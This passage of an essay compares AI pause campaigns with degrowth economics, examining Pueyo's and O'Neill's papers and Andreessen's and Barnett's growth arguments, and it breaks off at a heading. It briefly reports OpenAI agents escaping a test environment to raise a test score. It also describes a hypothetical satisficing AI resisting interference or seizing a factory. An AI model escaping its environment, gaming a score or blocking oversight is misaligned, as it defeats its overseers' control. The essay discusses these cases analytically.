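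AI campaigners would find it hard to repeat the anti-GM movement's tactic of putting pressure on supermarkets. Shoppers who refused GM soya gave up almost nothing, because ordinary soya cost about the same and the benefits of GM crops went mainly to farmers and seed companies. Giving up a chatbot, however, means losing a tool one uses. AI companies also reach most of their customers directly, so campaigners have few intermediaries to pressure. The nearest equivalents may be the investors and local councils that data centres depend on.

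A bigger difference is that Europe's moratorium worked for Europeans even though it did not bind anyone else. While it lasted, the area planted with GM crops worldwide doubled, from about 40 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004, but people who wanted them kept out of French fields still got their wish. A person who fears extinction from AI gains very little if Europe halts training and the United States and China carry on. The GM campaign is therefore a good precedent for local demands, such as keeping a data centre out of a town, but a poor one for a global pause. Its success also does not show that the fear was justified, and scientific academies have since found no evidence that approved GM foods are less safe to eat than conventional ones.

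### The cost to credibility

Some people who want AI regulated think protest now could do harm later. If warnings turn out to be false, or come from people who chain doors, legislators and the public might ignore further warnings when a dangerous system does appear.

When a predicted disaster does not happen, the damage to a campaigner's credibility should depend on how likely they said it was. Suppose one campaigner says there is a 99% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030, another says 10%, and a sceptic says 1%. If everyone is alive in 2031, the sceptic will have given that outcome 99 times the probability that the first campaigner did (99% against 1%), but only 1.1 times the probability that the second did (99% against 90%). Survival should therefore ruin the first campaigner's reputation and barely affect the second's. In practice, journalists may not be so careful, and opponents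 will quote the 99% against everyone. The risk to credibility is a strong argument against confident predictions and early dates, but a much weaker one against a march whose speakers admit they are unsure.

PauseAI replies that a movement has to exist before the crisis in which it is needed. Its leaders borrow an idea from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe moments when a single event draws in far more people than a movement's usual members and briefly makes unlikely changes possible. An organisation founded after the event would probably be too late to use it. Events in September 2026 gave this some support, because worried people had somewhere to sign up within hours, though few of them had marched by the end of November. People who argue for saving credibility also tend to overlook a risk of waiting. If the first undeniable sign of danger is a system that nobody can switch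 off, it will be too late for that credibility to help.

Polarisation is a more serious worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A backlash against protest should have lowered conservatives' concern, but it barely changed. Protest may have prevented a rise among conservatives, but liberals had other reasons to become more worried, including a Republican president who opposed slowing AI down. Whatever the cause, the gap will make it harder for campaigners to win the Republican votes they need in Congress.

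## What degrowth economists say about AGI

Degrowth writers want rich countries to plan a smaller economy for ecological and social ends. They mostly blame the economy in which companies build AI, whereas campaigners for a pause see AI itself as the danger and want governments to restrain it. Few degrowth writers have written about AGI at any length. The fullest arguments are in two papers, one by Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, and the other by the ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and four colleagues. In these papers, neither Pueyo nor O'Neill's group calls for a pause or a ban.

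### Pueyo's equation

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) presents a thought experiment in which engineers have already solved alignment, the problem that most worries AI safety researchers. Governments in this world follow neoliberal policies, which means they create markets and then try not to interfere with them. Pueyo asks what competition between firms would do to people under these conditions.

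His answer depends on retained earnings (*RE*), the money that firms keep after paying everyone else and can spend on expansion. In slightly simplified notation, the total for all firms is

*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

*F* is the value of what firms produce, which depends on natural resources, labour, capital and the state of the environment. *L* is labour and *w* is wages, so *wL* is the wage bill. *K* is capital, including intelligent machines. Firms pay households dividends and interest at the rate *i* for supplying capital. Capital depreciates at the rate *δ*. Net taxes are *g*.

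Suppose firms produce goods worth 100, pay 55 in wages, 15 in dividends and interest and 10 in taxes, and lose 15 to wear on equipment. They retain 5. If they could produce the same goods with the same wear but pay no wages, dividends or interest and only 2 in taxes, they would retain 83.

Drawing on evolutionary economics, Pueyo argues that firms that retain more of their earnings grow faster and so come to make up more of the economy, whether or not their managers want this outcome. If two firms of the same size each earn 20% a year on their capital, and one pays half its earnings to shareholders while the other reinvests everything, the first grows by 10% a year and the second by 20%. After 50 years the second is about 78 times as large.

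Pueyo thinks superintelligent machines would weaken the limits that workers, owners and governments now place on firms. If machines did every job, firms would pay no wages. But he thinks people might remain cheaper for simple work, because machines need scarce minerals, whereas human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles. In that case, firms would pay them just enough to survive and keep working, and would use AI to make them crave both work and consumption. Machines would take over the demanding mental jobs, including those of senior managers.

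Payments to capital would also shrink, because firms that paid households nothing would outgrow the rest. Taxes would not necessarily fall to zero. Governments that existed mainly to serve markets would negotiate the level of tax with firms, and would still provide surveillance and policing.

Pueyo disputes the usual reply, which he attributes to Nick Bostrom, that even a tiny share of an enormous economy would make everyone rich. He argues that growth might occur mostly online while food remained scarce. If someone's income rose tenfold but competition for land raised food prices fiftyfold, they could buy only a fifth as much food as before.

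### Would the owners lose?

Pueyo's most unusual claim is that capitalists would lose along with everyone else. He compares people who live off the profits of automated firms to parasites on an organism that is more intelligent than they are and has more control. Unlike parasites in nature, shareholders could not survive by reproducing quickly.

This is the weakest step in the argument. A firm that pays no dividends can still enrich its owners, because the earnings it keeps raise the value of their shares. Berkshire Hathaway paid no dividends for decades under Warren Buffett, and its shareholders did very well. An owned firm can therefore reinvest everything and grow just as fast as the firms with no effective owners that Pueyo expects to win the competition.

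Selection also barely disadvantages firms that make small payments to their owners. A firm earning 20% a year that paid out 1% of its earnings would grow by 19.8% a year, and after 50 years it would be only 8% smaller than a rival that paid out nothing. Owners could live on that 1% if the firm were large enough. They would be ruined only if they lost legal control, or if essentials became as expensive as Pueyo fears. The parasite comparison does not settle the matter, since pensioners also live on other people's output and are secure because they have votes and legal rights.

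Another doubt is whether a fully automated economy would have enough customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, aleximas quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that full automation would send a mass-market economy into decline, because the people who lose their wages are also the people who buy the products. Pueyo answers that firms would buy from one another, building machines to build more machines. This is possible in accounting terms, since investment is part of demand. In the 1930s, John von Neumann described an economy that reinvests its whole surplus. Pueyo concedes that such growth would serve no purpose, and that it is unclear whether the whole economy would grow fastest if each firm tried to grow.

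The thought experiment's conclusion depends heavily on its political assumption. Average tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from about 25% of GDP in 1965 to about 34% in 2023, although tax rates on company profits fell. Governments have therefore kept far more power to redistribute income than the thought experiment allows. Pueyo thinks they would find it harder to use that power once every part of life depended on AI. That is a reason for governments to act early, but it does not show that they will fail to do so.

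### Pueyo's remedy

Because everyone would lose, Pueyo hopes social movements can persuade the rich that degrowth is in their interest. Governments would put markets under democratic control, without necessarily planning the whole economy. They would also change which firms succeed. Pueyo recommends the "common good balance sheet" devised by the Austrian writer Christian Felber, which scores firms on their social and environmental conduct. Customers, banks and public bodies would favour firms with good scores, so paying decent wages and using fewer resources would help a firm grow. The score could include how dangerous a firm's software was.

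A shareholder might accept all this and still automate, because one firm's restraint would not save the owners as a class and its rivals would take its customers. The balance sheet has the same weakness, since it could change which firms grow only if buyers applied it consistently across countries, and buyers often prefer the cheaper product. Pueyo's remedy therefore needs some of the same international enforcement whose necessity makes a pause treaty hard to achieve.

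Pueyo doubts that governments could simply prohibit dangerous features in AI. He cites a 2015 remark by Stuart Russell that nobody knew how to write such rules, because software is so varied and hard to describe. The limits on training computation that pause campaigners propose partly avoid this problem, because inspectors can apply them without understanding the software. Pueyo expects degrowth to slow innovation by easing competition, but he would let people decide democratically how far to develop AI. He also warns that a "point of no return", after which reform would be impossible, could come well before superintelligence.

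### Growth as an inherited goal

O'Neill and colleagues, unlike Pueyo, treat alignment as unsolved. They argue that the problem is partly economic, because companies that build AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue growth too. A superintelligent system might then see people as "little more than additional resources".

Taken literally, this claim is wrong about how training works. Developers train a language model to predict text, and then to give answers that people rate highly or to complete tasks, not to raise GDP. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment were pursuing a better test score, not economic growth. A nonprofit or a state laboratory could have run the same test and had the same accident.

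The argument is stronger as a claim about companies. Firms competing for profit have reasons to release models early, test them less and give them more independence. This helps explain why a company might build a dangerous system despite its staff's warnings, but removing the profit motive would not necessarily make the system safe.

### Satisficing

O'Neill and colleagues' main alternative is satisficing, which means meeting several needs sufficiently, within limits, instead of maximising any one measure. They would set the targets with the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum that people need in areas such as health and education, and its outer ring marks the environmental damage that the planet can bear. A good economy stays between the two. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) proposes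 a principle for steering AI towards planetary stability, and O'Neill and colleagues would also use the Doughnut to supply indicators for it.

Suppose one plan raises output by 40% but leaves a tenth of the population hungry and exceeds the emissions limit. Another raises output by 5%, feeds everyone and stays within the limit. A planner who maximises output chooses the first plan, but a satisficer rejects it however large the gain, because extra output cannot compensate for missing food.

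This is a reasonable rule for a government, but it does not by itself make a powerful machine safe. Consider an AI told to make at least 100 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly. If it prefers whichever plan is most likely to succeed, it has a reason to make more, build better sensors and stop anyone from interfering. It is still optimising, but for the probability of success, a problem Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence*. Its designers could tell it to accept any plan with a 95% chance of working, but a plan to seize a factory might also meet that standard.

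Environmental ceilings would rule out some drastic plans if the designers thought of all the limits in advance and the machine stayed within them. Alignment researchers already face both problems. O'Neill and colleagues give no method for training a model to satisfice, and training is itself a form of optimisation.

### Caps and compute budgets

O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps on the energy or materials that AI uses, and "compute budgets", which would ration computation. Their reason is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it. If data centres halved the energy needed to answer a question but people asked three times as many, total energy use would rise by 50%. A cap would prevent this directly, while taxes on environmental damage would discourage it by making wasteful uses more expensive.

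These caps resemble PauseAI's training limit, but they would restrict the total energy use of many data centres rather than the computation used to train a single model. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips takes roughly 10 gigawatt-hours, allowing for cooling and for chips running at 40% of their top speed. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in about four days. A country could therefore cut its data centres' energy use sharply and still leave room for a training run that PauseAI would forbid. Conversely, PauseAI's rule would let companies run any number of permitted models. A compute budget could limit both individual training runs and the total, but O'Neill and colleagues do not specify one.

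### Common ownership and work

O'Neill and colleagues want societies to govern AI as a commons, a shared resource whose users help make the rules. They suggest turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits, nationalising AI development, or creating an international institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva.

OpenAI's history is a warning about the first option. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm four years later to raise money for computing. Nationalisation could intensify a race between governments. The paper supports nationalisation by quoting Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wanted a government project largely so that the United States would stay ahead of China. An international institution fits the argument better because it would bring the competitors together, but it could still build AGI.

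O'Neill and colleagues also examined how automation could affect people's sense of purpose. They compared 417 occupations using two estimates of how easily machines could do the work. By the 2013 estimate, the most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. That relationship weakened or reversed under the 2023 estimate, which took account of language models and included teachers and therapists among the exposed. Exposure does not mean a job will disappear, since AI may only speed up some of its tasks. But the result helps explain why they prefer guaranteed jobs in care and education to a universal basic income, which would replace people's wages but not their work.

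### Convivial tools and autonomous agents

Ivan Illich, a social critic whom degrowth writers often cite, called a tool convivial if it increases people's independence and they can control it themselves. On this basis, O'Neill and colleagues prefer specialised AI tools to agents that make decisions on people's behalf. Their example of a specialised tool is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They also support Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it.

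Of the degrowth economists' proposals, the preference for tools over agents is closest to what the pause groups want, and it could reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But companies could easily turn a tool into an agent with a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries it out. They would have a reason to do so, because customers pay for agents to save work.

It is also doubtful that AlphaFold is convivial. *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context* (Meyers, 2024) assesses a much less ambitious use of machine learning, software that monitors factory equipment and predicts when it will need repair. Marion Meyers used a matrix designed by the degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter. The matrix covers whether a technology strengthens human relationships, who can make or use it, how easily they can adapt it, and how it affects living things.

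The software did badly for three main reasons. Few people can understand the models or make the chips. Mining, manufacturing and computing damage the environment. And the system needs so much data storage that many firms would have to rent space from a few large cloud companies. AlphaFold has similar problems, and a frontier model has them on a larger scale.

Meyers does not conclude that a degrowth society should reject AI. Illich accepted that a convivial society could keep some non-convivial tools, and Meyers suggests open-source models, community-run cloud services and worker votes on which systems to adopt. She was harsher in Postwachstum's *Artificial Intelligence or Capitalisms Golden Tool* (2025), where she wrote that AI could drive growth by speeding up the invention of products. Her example is the fashion company Shein, which scans social media for trends and releases about 2,000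 new items a day. She wants people to refuse such uses and asks whether a society that had abandoned growth would want AI at all.

### Disagreements about technology

A few writers in or near the degrowth movement would go further than PauseAI. Wilbert, in *Decolonizing the degrowth movements*, wants a "programmatic rejection of technological development" and recalls that in 2009 Serge Latouche, a French pioneer of degrowth, proposed a moratorium on technological and scientific innovation, which would have covered far more than frontier AI.

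Latouche has since attacked academic degrowth research as a set of conceptual monstrosities. In *Réponse à Serge Latouche*, Parrique (2025) replies that Latouche never defined his own subject rigorously. In *Defining degrowth*, Parrique (2025) derives a definition from a study of 115 other definitions. It concerns production, consumption and democratic planning, and does not mention technology.

Jason Hickel, one of the best-known academic advocates of degrowth, is friendlier to innovation. In *On Technology and Degrowth*, he argues that rich countries need better batteries, trains and solar panels, but can fund them directly without growing the whole economy. Engineers who now write advertising algorithms could work on these technologies instead. He does not discuss AGI, but by his reasoning a government might support AI for managing an electricity grid and discourage AI for selling clothes.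 The 2025 conference talk *Cooperative AI and the Ethics of Entanglement* is more hopeful and presents AI as a possible catalyst for a post-growth society.

The Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito takes the bleakest view. In *Techno-Capitalism and the Perfect Dictatorship*, he fears that technology companies will steer people's desires so smoothly that nobody resists, and he offers no way out. He also sees digital capitalism as stagnant despite its inventions, whereas O'Neill and colleagues worry that AGI could make growth explosive. If Saito is right about growth, the environmental argument against AI rests more on the resources AI already uses than on the growth it might cause.

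O'Neill and colleagues do see a use for AGI, which they suggest could help a democratic socialist economy work out how to meet people's needs with few resources, leaving citizens to choose between the plans. They think that enough computing power might answer the old objection that central planning is too complicated. But Friedrich Hayek, the economist most associated with that objection, also argued that planners lack the necessary information, because much of it is local and people reveal it only through their choices. More computing power would not give planners that information. Seeing a use for AGI also puts O'Neill and colleagues at odds with Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban.

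### Changing the economy or restricting the technology

Like degrowth economists, the pause groups blame competition, and Stop the AI Race designed its conditional pledge to remove the pressure that O'Neill and colleagues describe. Both O'Neill and Pull the Plug want citizens' assemblies. But the campaigners would change the rules for one industry and leave the rest of the economy to grow, while degrowth writers think the same incentives would produce other dangers elsewhere.

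Whether a treaty seems likely to succeed without wider economic change depends partly on the precedent. Growth-minded governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, but they have not ended the use of fossil fuels, even though, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, renewable energy is now cheaper. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels, because so much investment depends on it and it has no close substitute. Degrowth writers are therefore right to expect strong commercial resistance to a pause, but they have not shown that ending growth would be easier than overcoming that resistance.

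Ending capitalism would not end the race either. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without private companies, for reasons of security and prestige that would apply equally to AI. In an interview with Vetter (2025), Mario Pansera, who directs a post-growth research laboratory at the University of Vigo, said he would not classify China as capitalist, although it has plenty of industry and non-convivial technology. Many economists would disagree, but if he is right, one of the two leading AI powers already lacks the economic system that Pueyo blames. O'Neill and colleagues suggest internationalising AI development, which would address this rivalry but would require an agreement between governments much like the campaigners' treaty.

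Time is the most serious difficulty. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that institutions change more slowly than technology. The length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, and they calculate that if this continues, AI would be more than 1,000 times as capable by that measure within six years. They note that the trend may not hold for ordinary work, but no rich country has begun a planned transition to degrowth. If AGI is as close as they believe, their reforms would probably come too late to shape how companies build it. A pause could allow time for those reforms, so degrowth writers have a reason to support one even if they regard the economy as the deeper problem.

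## The charge that stopping AGI is degrowth

Most people who mention degrowth in arguments about AI are not degrowth economists, and they usually mean it as a criticism. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, treats degrowth and the fear of extinction as two forms of the same hostility to progress. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that AI will eventually drive so much growth that halting AI would mean halting growth. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, instead accuses people who take an AI pause seriously of inconsistency, because they dismiss degrowth with reasoning they reject when someone uses it against a pause.

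### Andreessen's list of enemies

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) names three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep an economy growing forever. He thinks a society that stops growing will fall into infighting and eventually collapse. AI matters more to him than other inventions because he sees it as a universal problem solver.

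He then describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life" and lists names it has gone by, including "existential risk", "de-growth", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He offers no evidence that these ideas belong to one campaign, and their supporters can disagree about his own goal for energy, which is for everyone to reach the rich world's energy use and then a thousand times that level. Degrowth advocates reject that goal, but a supporter of PauseAI could share it, because the group's treaty would limit the training of AI models, not energy use.

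People still often associate stopping AGI with degrowth. Jason Hickel, a degrowth advocate, says in *How Degrowth Will Reshape Technology*, from Tech Won't Save Us, that many people think degrowth is opposed to technology. Anyone who believes this is likely to see a campaign against one technology as part of degrowth.

Andreessen has a better argument about medicine. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. If a one-year pause delayed AI that would have prevented a tenth of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, about 6 million more people would die. But the world has more than 8 billion people, so the pause would still save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. Andreessen would presumably reply that a pause could not lower the chance at all,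 because he believes people will always be the masters of technology. He and the campaigners therefore disagree mainly about danger, and someone could accept everything he says about growth and still want a pause.

### Barnett's premises

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay of 2026, Barnett makes a more careful case. It has two parts, one about growth and one about risk, and it depends on eight premises:

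1. People who want a pause say they favour technology and growth, and make one exception for AI because its risks are unique. (Fact)
2. AI that can do human work will make economies grow at least ten times as fast. (Forecast)
3. AI will then be responsible for most innovation and most improvements in living standards. (Forecast)
4. Stopping AI would therefore shut off nearly all growth. (Forecast)
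5. AI's risks are not unique, because major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world. (Fact, on one reading of history)
6. AIs will be sapient beings with relationships and feelings of joy. (Forecast)
7. Their lives will matter too, so human extinction would not be the end of everything valuable. (Moral)
8. Material progress is worth the prospect of losing the world we know. (Moral)

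Barnett concludes from the growth premises that the "one exception" will become less credible as AI's share of growth rises. He uses the other premises to argue that AI does not deserve an exception in any case.

Barnett takes the tenfold increase from simple growth models in which a shortage of workers holds back the economy until machines can do their jobs. The models predict what would happen if AI could replace human labour generally, but not when it will. Barnett is "pretty confident" that robots will not have replaced even a tenth of today's manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. So on his own view, the exception is still fairly small.

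He compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology among many, but much of the next century's progress depended on it. The comparison illustrates well how large the eventual loss might be, and also when it would come. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached about half only around 1919. A ban in 1880 would hardly have reduced output in the 1880s. The loss would have been forgone growth, meaning output that people would otherwise have gained later.

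A pause on frontier training is also milder than a ban on electricity. Its equivalent in 1880 would have let people keep, copy and find new uses for the generators they had, but not build more powerful ones. Even that would have been a terrible policy, but mainly because nobody had reason to think that a bigger generator might kill everyone. Barnett has to rely on his argument about risk to address that difference between generators and AI.

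Barnett's historical example is farming, which displaced hunter-gatherers as it spread and wiped out whole cultures through war, slavery and population replacement. He says he is glad his ancestors accepted that trade. But many of the people who lost their way of life did not accept it. Farmers outnumbered them and pushed them out. If AI replaced humanity, living people would be in the hunter-gatherers' position. The example shows that something valuable can survive a catastrophe, but that is little comfort to the victims and gives them no reason to go along with it.

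The moral premises also fit awkwardly with Barnett's main reason for wanting faster progress. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he justifies acceleration largely by what it would do for the billions of people alive today, through faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. Extinction would kill these same people, so someone who puts them first can take little comfort in digital minds carrying on. Barnett avoids a contradiction because he predicts that people and AIs will live together peacefully, and he says AIs turning violent would be a terrible tragedy. His case, like Andreessen's, therefore depends on the risk being small.

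### One exception

The campaigns deny that they oppose technology. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, most people in the group consider themselves techno-optimists, and many work in AI development or love gadgets. The group offers no survey to support this claim, but its demands are consistent with it, since they would leave most present and future AI legal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They also applaud London's decision to burn coal and industrialise because industry raised the general standard of living, even though the smoke gave bystanders lung cancer. Few degrowth writers would say this.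 Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Andreessen on nuclear power. He thinks the failure to build more reactors may have been the West's worst mistake in his lifetime.

They make an exception for superintelligence because it puts so many people at risk. A person may gamble with their own life, and customers who understand a danger may accept it, but nobody is entitled to gamble with the whole species, least of all when the odds are bad. The same principle would rule out other inventions, such as a virus that might kill everyone, however useful the research, so it isn't an excuse made up for AI.

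In *Pausing AI is progress*, Elmore and De Simone answer the accelerationists on behalf of PauseAI US. They recall the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in mid-air, and argue that progress in aircraft means safer planes first and newer ones second. They accuse accelerationists of lumping all technologies together, and of assuming from past successes that the next one will turn out well too.

The second criticism has some force, because if a technology ended civilisation, nobody would be left to count it as a failure. But given the long record of useful inventions, people who think AI is different still have to give specific reasons. Elmore and De Simone give one when they argue that a superintelligent system, unlike a steam engine, would have its own goals. They don't, however, answer Barnett's point about growth. He could agree that safety is part of progress and still point out that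 they would give up most of the available growth.

### When the exception is most of the economy

Suppose an economy grows by 2.5% a year and AI accounts for half a percentage point of that. Stopping AI would give up a fifth of the growth. If AI's contribution later rises to 18 points while the rest of the economy still contributes 2, stopping AI would give up nine tenths. Barnett is right that someone who is "pro-growth, with one exception" would then support very little of the available growth.

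The economy in this example would still grow by 2% a year without AI, which is about what rich countries have been used to. Stopping AI could therefore remove nearly all growth and still leave an economy that keeps getting larger. Growth might fall below 2% if AI had already taken over most research and too few people had trained to do it. That is a serious worry about a late ban that removed working systems, but less so about a pause on new training, because the AI systems already doing research would continue.

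Barnett also shifts between arguing about AI in general and about AI better than today's. A frontier pause would forgo only the growth that needs more capable models. One reader of his essay predicted that, even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted existing systems to uses such as robotics. Barnett was very sceptical, because he thought most pause proposals would limit the supply of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and so make robots more expensive to train as well. Developers train robots partly on simulated data, which also takes a lot of computing to produce. He accepted that robotics would suffer less than language models, since a lack of data holds it back more than a lack of chips.

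This objection is fair against plans that restrict chips directly, but PauseAI's treaty would not at first reduce the number of chips on sale. Companies that could no longer do enormous training runs might have chips to spare for other uses. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) argues that a well-designed pause could temporarily speed up technology other than AGI, because it need not ban all AI. The essay concedes that a pause would slow progress in the long run if superintelligence is as powerful as people expect.

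An exception can also be very large without amounting to opposition to growth. Fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, yet few people would call a minister who wants to phase them out anti-energy. But that minister can propose replacing them with wind, solar and nuclear power, while the campaigners can offer only narrower systems and slower human research in place of AGI. The more AI contributes to growth, the more their case has to rest on the danger, because they can't promise people the same prosperity without AGI.

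### The complaint from the Effective Altruism Forum

The forum contributor likens the case for a pause to the case for degrowth, without saying that a pause is degrowth, and complains that effective altruists take only the first seriously. Both cases hold that an activity brings great benefits but may lead to an irreversible disaster, and that governments should restrain it because the people who profit will not stop by themselves. Opponents of either policy reply that the activity is good and that stopping it is impossible anyway. The contributor argues that effective altruists find this reply maddening when somebody makes it about AI, but use it themselves about economic growth.

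The post describes ecological collapse as a possible existential risk because, though it would not kill everyone, it could drastically and permanently reduce what humanity can achieve. As evidence of neglect, its author cites a forum search that returned 22 results for "degrowth" and 5,287 for "AI". The count shows what members like to discuss, but not whether their views on growth are well reasoned. Others pointed to articles by effective altruists arguing against degrowth, and the author then found some sympathetic to it.

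Several people replied that the arguments for pausing AI and for degrowth have a similar form but different premises. One critic thought that climate change was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, that ordinary policies and better technology would probably lead to clean energy, and that degrowth would kill more people than it saved. The same critic thought AI posed a large existential risk, which a pause would probably reduce. Someone who holds these views can consistently support a pause and reject degrowth.

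This critic also said that if they thought the chance of a climate catastrophe within about twelve years was above 10%, they would support degrowth policies that seemed likely to reduce it. The contributor objected that climate is only part of the problem, since human activity has exceeded safe limits in most of the natural systems that scientists monitor. They can settle this disagreement only by looking at the evidence, so the contributor was right to ask for more engagement, even though the comparison doesn't show that either policy is good.

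Those who replied also argued that a pause would be more feasible than degrowth. People mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so it should be easier to persuade them to forgo better AI than to consume less. This is plausible for someone who uses a chatbot and would keep it under a pause, but less so for an investor whose savings already depend on hopes for AGI. A stronger reason is that only a few companies make frontier chips and models, whereas degrowth would require changes in nearly every industry and household in rich countries. The contributor accepted that degrowth might be harder to achieve, but argued that a large enough danger would still make it worth attempting.

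### Four policies and four points

Whether a halt resembles degrowth depends on its supporters' aims, what it restricts, whether it lowers present output and whether it is meant to be temporary. Degrowth aims to shrink the economy. It would restrict energy and material use across much of the economy, lower present output and have no end date. The table compares four policies on these points.

| Policy | Intention | What it restricts | Does present output fall? | Is it meant to end? |
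|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier training | Prevent loss of control | More powerful general models | Not directly | Yes, on conditions |
| Permanent AGI ban | Prevent extinction | AGI, and in some versions existing models | Only if it withdraws existing models | No |
| Freeze on data centres | Mixed, partly ecological | Buildings, and so energy and materials | Yes, in construction | Usually |
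| Ban on all AI use | Depends on who proposes it | Every AI product | Yes | Depends on the law |

A pause on frontier training has none of these features, at least in principle, since any recession it caused would be unintended. But it is unclear whether the pause would end. PauseAI asks for safety and democratic control, and Elmore and De Simone suggest that society might need much more. Their possible conditions include trusted national and global institutions, plans for handling mass job losses, broad consent (perhaps through a global referendum), and a cultural shift in which people think more deeply about the future. They would also have people weigh superintelligence against an indefinite pause.

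A pause that ends only when a cultural shift is complete might last as long as its supporters wished, because no one could say for certain when that had happened. Even a pause with a fixed end date can last longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium affecting its oldest nuclear reactors. Within months it had decided to give up nuclear power, and it closed its last reactor in 2023. Critics are therefore entitled to judge a pause by how long it might last. But a long pause on one kind of AI is different from a plan to shrink the economy.

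A permanent AGI ban, like degrowth, has no end date, but it would prohibit one product, and other industries could keep growing. Nobody began building a new nuclear power station in the United States between 1978 and 2013, and real American GDP more than doubled over that period. Nuclear power was never going to provide most of the country's growth, however, so a ban on AGI could prevent far more growth if Barnett's forecasts are right. Stop AI's version is closer to degrowth than ControlAI's because it would withdraw working models, but it would not stop companies from making more cars or flying more planes.

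The charge is more reasonable when applied to data centres. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, called Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez "the degrowth duo" when they proposed a national moratorium in 2026. Their bill would stop the building and expansion of data centres until Congress passed a framework for regulating AI, and would ban exports of AI chips to countries without equivalent laws. Construction counts towards GDP in the year it happens, so a halt would lower present output. It would also directly limit the use of electricity and materials, as degrowth policies do.

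This criticism also comes from the left. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that at least twelve American states had seen moratorium proposals, and that Maine's legislature passed one before the governor vetoed it. The article says such laws would "curb digital growth" by depriving it of energy, and calls a moratorium a terrible idea that raises serious concerns about equity. Its objection suggests that someone can dislike the concentration of power in AI companies without wanting to limit the industry's physical size.

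These moratoria have different aims. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want union jobs, a public share of AI companies' wealth and a local right to refuse a site, and none of these requires a smaller economy. A union that won its terms might want as many data centres as possible. Other proponents are concerned with ecological limits. *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by Resilience, a programme of the Post Carbon Institute, introduces a "Limits to AI Act" to contain AI's threats to humanity and the natural world.

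City Journal doubts that the freeze Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would ever end. The framework would have to "prevent job displacement", which the magazine points out could include workers changing jobs even while total employment rises. That reading would make the condition almost impossible to meet. But Congress cannot bind its successors, so a later majority could lift the moratorium with an ordinary law, whatever standards the original law had set.

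A ban on all AI use would do the most immediate damage to output, because firms and people would lose tools they already rely on. None of the main campaigns asks for one, though Stop AI's lower training cap would come close in practice. PauseAI accepts the use of AI for its own work, including translating its website, and warns its members against "purity spirals" about being against AI. The slogan "No AI" is easier to find among degrowth supporters. In October, DegrowthUK (2026) shared "The case for AI degrowth", an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Matthias Schmelzer and Steffen Lange, and added the tag "No_AI". The tag is DegrowthUK's own, and arguing for less AI does not necessarily mean arguing for a total ban.

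Even a total ban could fail to produce degrowth, because the use of energy and materials might not fall. If a country closed its data centres and sold the spare electricity to aluminium smelters, it would use as much energy as before and more ore, even if GDP fell because the aluminium was worth less than the AI services.

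## What a pause would cost in growth

A pause on frontier training would mainly mean giving up future gains in output. Suppose a country's output is 100 this year. Five years of growth at 2%, about the usual rate in rich countries, would bring it to 110. If AI raised growth to 10%, output would reach 161. Under a degrowth plan that shrank the economy by 2% a year, it would fall to 90.

If a pause kept the country growing at 2% a year when it could have grown at 10%, its people would be 10% richer after five years, but 31% poorer than they could have been. The forgone growth would equal 51% of their starting income. Average income would never fall, whereas the degrowth plan lowers output on purpose.

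If growth then rose to 10%, output would reach 161 in the ninth year instead of the fifth, about four years late. The delay is shorter than the pause because the economy kept growing slowly during it. However fast AI might have made the economy grow, a five-year pause can't set it back by more than five years unless output shrinks or growth is slower after the pause than it would have been without one. How much people lose in those years depends on how fast the economy would grow with and without more capable AI.

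### What AI adds now

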